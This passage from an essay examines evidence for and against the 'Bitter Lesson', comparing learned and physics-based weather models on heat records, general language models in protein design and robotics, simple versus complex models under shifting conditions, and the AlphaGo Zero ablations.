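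Later studies explain much of the result differently. Each learned model gives a single forecast and is trained to keep its average error small, so it predicts close to the middle of the possible outcomes. Suppose that 36, 38, 40, 42 and 44 degrees are equally likely and the record is 41. The forecast with the smallest average squared error is 40. It is 3 degrees too low on average on days that break the record, and 4 degrees too low on days above 43. A model that predicted the average perfectly would therefore show the same growing error, even if nothing limited how high it could forecast.

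HRES simulates a single possible future, which can be as extreme as real weather but may put the extreme on the wrong day. *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?* (Biegert, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) counts both kinds of error in forecasts for 2022. The earlier study's first author also worked on this one. The table converts the paper's error rates into numbers per 1,000 heat records.

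| Model | Records forecast | Records missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| HRES (physics) | 531 | 469 | 990 |
| GraphCast | 301 | 699 | 298 |
| Aurora | 268 | 732 | 112 |
| Pangu-Weather | 184 | 816 | 182 |

HRES scores best when only days on which a record fell are counted, which leaves out the false alarms in the last column. When false alarms are included, the learned models score better at longer ranges, but this kind of score can count a false alarm three times as heavily as a miss. Which model is more useful depends on the user. HRES catches 263 more records than Aurora but raises 878 more false alarms, so a city should prefer HRES if missing a record does more than about 3.3 times as much harm as a false alarm.

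Another approach is to turn every model's forecasts into probabilities by the same statistical method and compare the probabilities. *Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events* (2026) reports that GraphCast beats HRES in this comparison for every variable, type of record and range considered. But the method fits the probabilities to the same data used to score them, so it measures how much information a forecast contains rather than how well anyone could have used it at the time.

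The fairest test uses models that produce probabilities directly. In *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models*, Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026) compared two learned ensembles, each a set of dozens of forecasts, with the European Centre's physics-based ensemble. They also tested the physics-based ensemble after a statistical correction fitted to forecasts from 2018 and 2019. All the figures are for temperatures over land in 2022.

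| | WeatherNext 2 | WeatherGen | Physics, corrected | Physics, uncorrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Better than uncorrected physics on all days, 3 days ahead | 25% | 17% | 14% | – |
| Better than uncorrected physics at giving the chance of a heat record, 3 days ahead | 24% | 21% | 14% | – |
| Records hotter than every forecast in the ensemble | 9–17% | 11–21% | 9–16% | 39–45% |

On the record-breaking days, the average forecast was wrong by 1.4 to 2.9 degrees for the learned and the corrected ensembles, and by 2.8 to 4.1 degrees for the uncorrected ensemble. The second row of the table is better evidence, because these errors again come only from record-breaking days. In London on 19 July 2022, the temperature was higher than in all 50 physics-based forecasts made 12 hours earlier, while the learned ensembles had given that temperature a substantial chance.

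Two standard reconstructions of the weather in 2022 differ on which days set heat records. One contains 622,799 records and the other 795,818, with only 317,268 in common. The learned ensembles had a large advantage on the reconstruction used to tune them, but an inconsistent one on the other. Wessel and colleagues therefore checked the forecasts against 5,778 weather stations. The learned ensembles did better there too, but by a smaller margin. Between 50% and 52% of station records exceeded every forecast in a learned ensemble, compared with 62% to 63% for physics-based forecasts.

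*Beyond the record* (Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues, 2026) examined how four learned ensembles performed as conditions moved further beyond past records. Two days ahead, their advantage over a physics-based ensemble in a score focused on heat records was 18–34% at the old record and 55–62% at a much higher threshold. But only 28 observations passed the higher threshold, and much of the gain came from days that did not, because the physics-based ensemble predicted such heat about eight times too often. When the extreme heat did occur, WeatherNext 2's forecasts were 18% worse than the physics-based ones. The learned ensembles did better on days when extreme cold occurred, and the results for wind were mixed.

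For heat, then, relying on likeness to past data has worked better than the 2025 study suggested. One reason may be that a local record need not be new to a model trained on data from the whole world, since a temperature unprecedented in London is common in Seville. The large failure in the 2022 figures was in the physics-based ensemble, whose forecasts were too similar to one another and too often too cool. The problem came from approximating conditions near the ground, which any forecasting model has to do, rather than from the ensemble's basic equations. A simple correction learned from past errors removed most of the misses. The evidence does not show that learned models can cope with a climate unlike any in their data, and Wessel and colleagues do not claim that it does.

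### General-purpose models in specialised work

Sutton's argument would eventually apply to specialised learned models too, if one general model could do their work. Protein design is a recent test of this. OpenAI had earlier trained a dedicated model on proteins, with added information about their evolution and function (*Accelerating life sciences research with Retro Biosciences*). In November 2026, it reported in *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* that its general-purpose models can design new proteins by reasoning and writing code. In laboratory tests, proteins based on GPT-6.2's designs showed evidence of binding to five targets. About 11% of the designs bound, according to *OpenAI says 11% of protein designs bound to targets* (UA.News, 2026).

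Specialised models helped supply the sequences and choose which candidates to test. The experiment therefore shows that a general model can direct this work and contribute designs, but the general and specialised models achieved the 11% together.

Robot control is a purer test of generality. In *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (November 2026), the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis tested how well language models could control a simulated humanoid in ten tasks. The best model, GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 61 of 100 attempts. That is remarkable for a model not built to control robots, but a 39% failure rate is too high for it to replace a specialised controller, and a simulation leaves out much of what goes wrong with real machines.

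*The Illusion of Replacement* (Rezaee, 2026) reviews 186 papers on whether language-based models can replace specialised ones in nine areas, including tables, graphs, images and chemistry. The language-based models did best where labelled examples were very scarce. With tables, for instance, a language model can draw on what it learned in earlier training about the subject of the columns, but ordinary decision-tree methods overtake it as the number of examples grows. The strongest case for replacement came from chemistry, where a transformer trained on 1.1 billion molecules written as text strings beat networks designed for molecular graphs on several tasks, although smaller models of the same type handled rings and branches poorly.

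Rezaee found no general replacement and concludes that specialisation has moved. Protein researchers who had relied on sequences alone added symbols for three-dimensional shape, and chemists reconnected their language models to tools that handle molecular graphs. In other systems, a language model picks and combines specialised programs, which Rezaee calls orchestration. OpenAI's protein work partly fits that description. The review is limited because one person chose the papers, 40% of the works it cites had no confirmed peer-reviewed publication, and it came out three months before OpenAI's protein results.

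### When conditions change

Lukas (2026), in *Epistemic Compression*, argues that the Bitter Lesson holds only for stable problems with plenty of data. Go is stable because its rules never change, while conditions in hospitals, markets and the law do. Where conditions change, a flexible model learns patterns that soon stop being true, and a simple model based on expert knowledge does better because it cannot represent those patterns. Some systems for detecting COVID-19 in chest X-rays, for example, had learned to recognise hospital tags or the word "portable" on the image. A doctor who refuses to let a model use the time of admission is imposing a hard bias to prevent such mistakes.

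The argument is plausible, but its evidence is weaker than it looks. Lukas scored 15 fields for stability and reports that the score indicated the better type of model in 13 of them. Ten of the fields had shifting conditions, and the simple model was counted as the winner in eight of those. But a simple model could win by losing less accuracy when conditions changed, even if it was still less accurate than the other model.

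Predicting deaths in intensive care shows the difference this makes. Models are scored by the chance that they rank a randomly chosen patient who died as more at risk than a randomly chosen patient who survived, so a score of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

| Period | Simple model | Neural network |
|---|---|---|
| 2008–2014 (training) | 0.733 | 0.954 |
| 2015–2016 | 0.716 | 0.740 |
| 2017–2019 | 0.739 | 0.760 |

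The network scored higher in every period, but Lukas counts this result in favor of the simple model, whose score hardly changed. The network's 0.954 was its score on the training data, so some of its decline is probably ordinary overfitting and would have happened even if the hospital had not changed. The models also differed in the information they used as well as in complexity, since the network used every numerical measurement available and the simple model used nine chosen by experts.

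The results for the ten shifting fields are different when the models are compared by accuracy under the new conditions. The simple model was ahead in six, the complex one in three, and they tied in predicting which offenders would be arrested again. One of the six, loan defaults, was nearly a tie, at 0.674 to 0.671. The strongest evidence for simple models comes from investment, where splitting money equally among all the assets earned a return per unit of risk of 0.89, compared with 0.54 for a method that estimated how the assets move together. The results still favour simple models in shifting conditions, but six out of ten hand-picked fields is not enough to support a rule.

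A large drop matters to users who rely on the score they were promised. A hospital that expected 0.954 and got 0.740 might trust the network far too much. Testing a model on later data before using it would correct this, and would also have shown that the network was the better choice.

### Why these histories cannot isolate one assumption

Successive systems differ in many ways at once, so it is hard to tell how much of an improvement came from removing human knowledge. AlphaGo Zero, which used no human games or hand-designed features, defeated the AlphaGo that had beaten Lee Sedol. DeepMind rated the two programs at 5,185 and 3,739 on the Elo scale, where a lead of 400 points means winning about ten games for every one lost. It also found that two changes to the network's design, unrelated to human knowledge, were each worth about 600 points of the 1,446-point gap. AlphaGo Master, which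 had the new design but still used human games and hand-designed features, was rated 4,858, only 327 points below AlphaGo Zero. By that comparison, removing the human knowledge explains less than a quarter of the gap, and differences in training could account for some of that.

The value of an assumption can also depend on the rest of the system. When AlphaFold 2's designers removed the component with built-in rotational symmetry, accuracy fell only slightly. It fell much further when they also stopped the network from feeding its answer back in for refinement. Either test alone would have been a misleading measure of how much the component mattered.

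Learned systems also sometimes depend on knowledge that their designers left out. The learned weather models were trained on reconstructions of past weather, which scientists make by combining observations with a physics-based model. Most of them also start each forecast from a physics-based system's estimate of the state of the atmosphere. Comparing their forecasts with physics-based ones shows which method predicts better from that starting point, but not how well anyone could forecast without physics.

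Sutton's choice of cases adds a further bias. He picked famous contests after the winners were known, and in two of the four, chess and Go, a computer can generate as much practice as its computing power allows. In medicine, more computing power does not provide new patients to learn from. There is no equally famous list of fields where built-in knowledge was never overtaken, because nothing dramatic happened in them.

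Even studies designed as comparisons often have these problems. Of the twelve on which Rezaee relies most, only four reported or controlled the computing budget, and in four, one side had information that the other lacked. In a better-controlled study, Tan and colleagues removed or replaced the language model in three well-known forecasting systems built around one, leaving the rest of each system unchanged. Across 13 datasets, the versions without the language model were more accurate in most comparisons and up to a thousand times faster to train and run.
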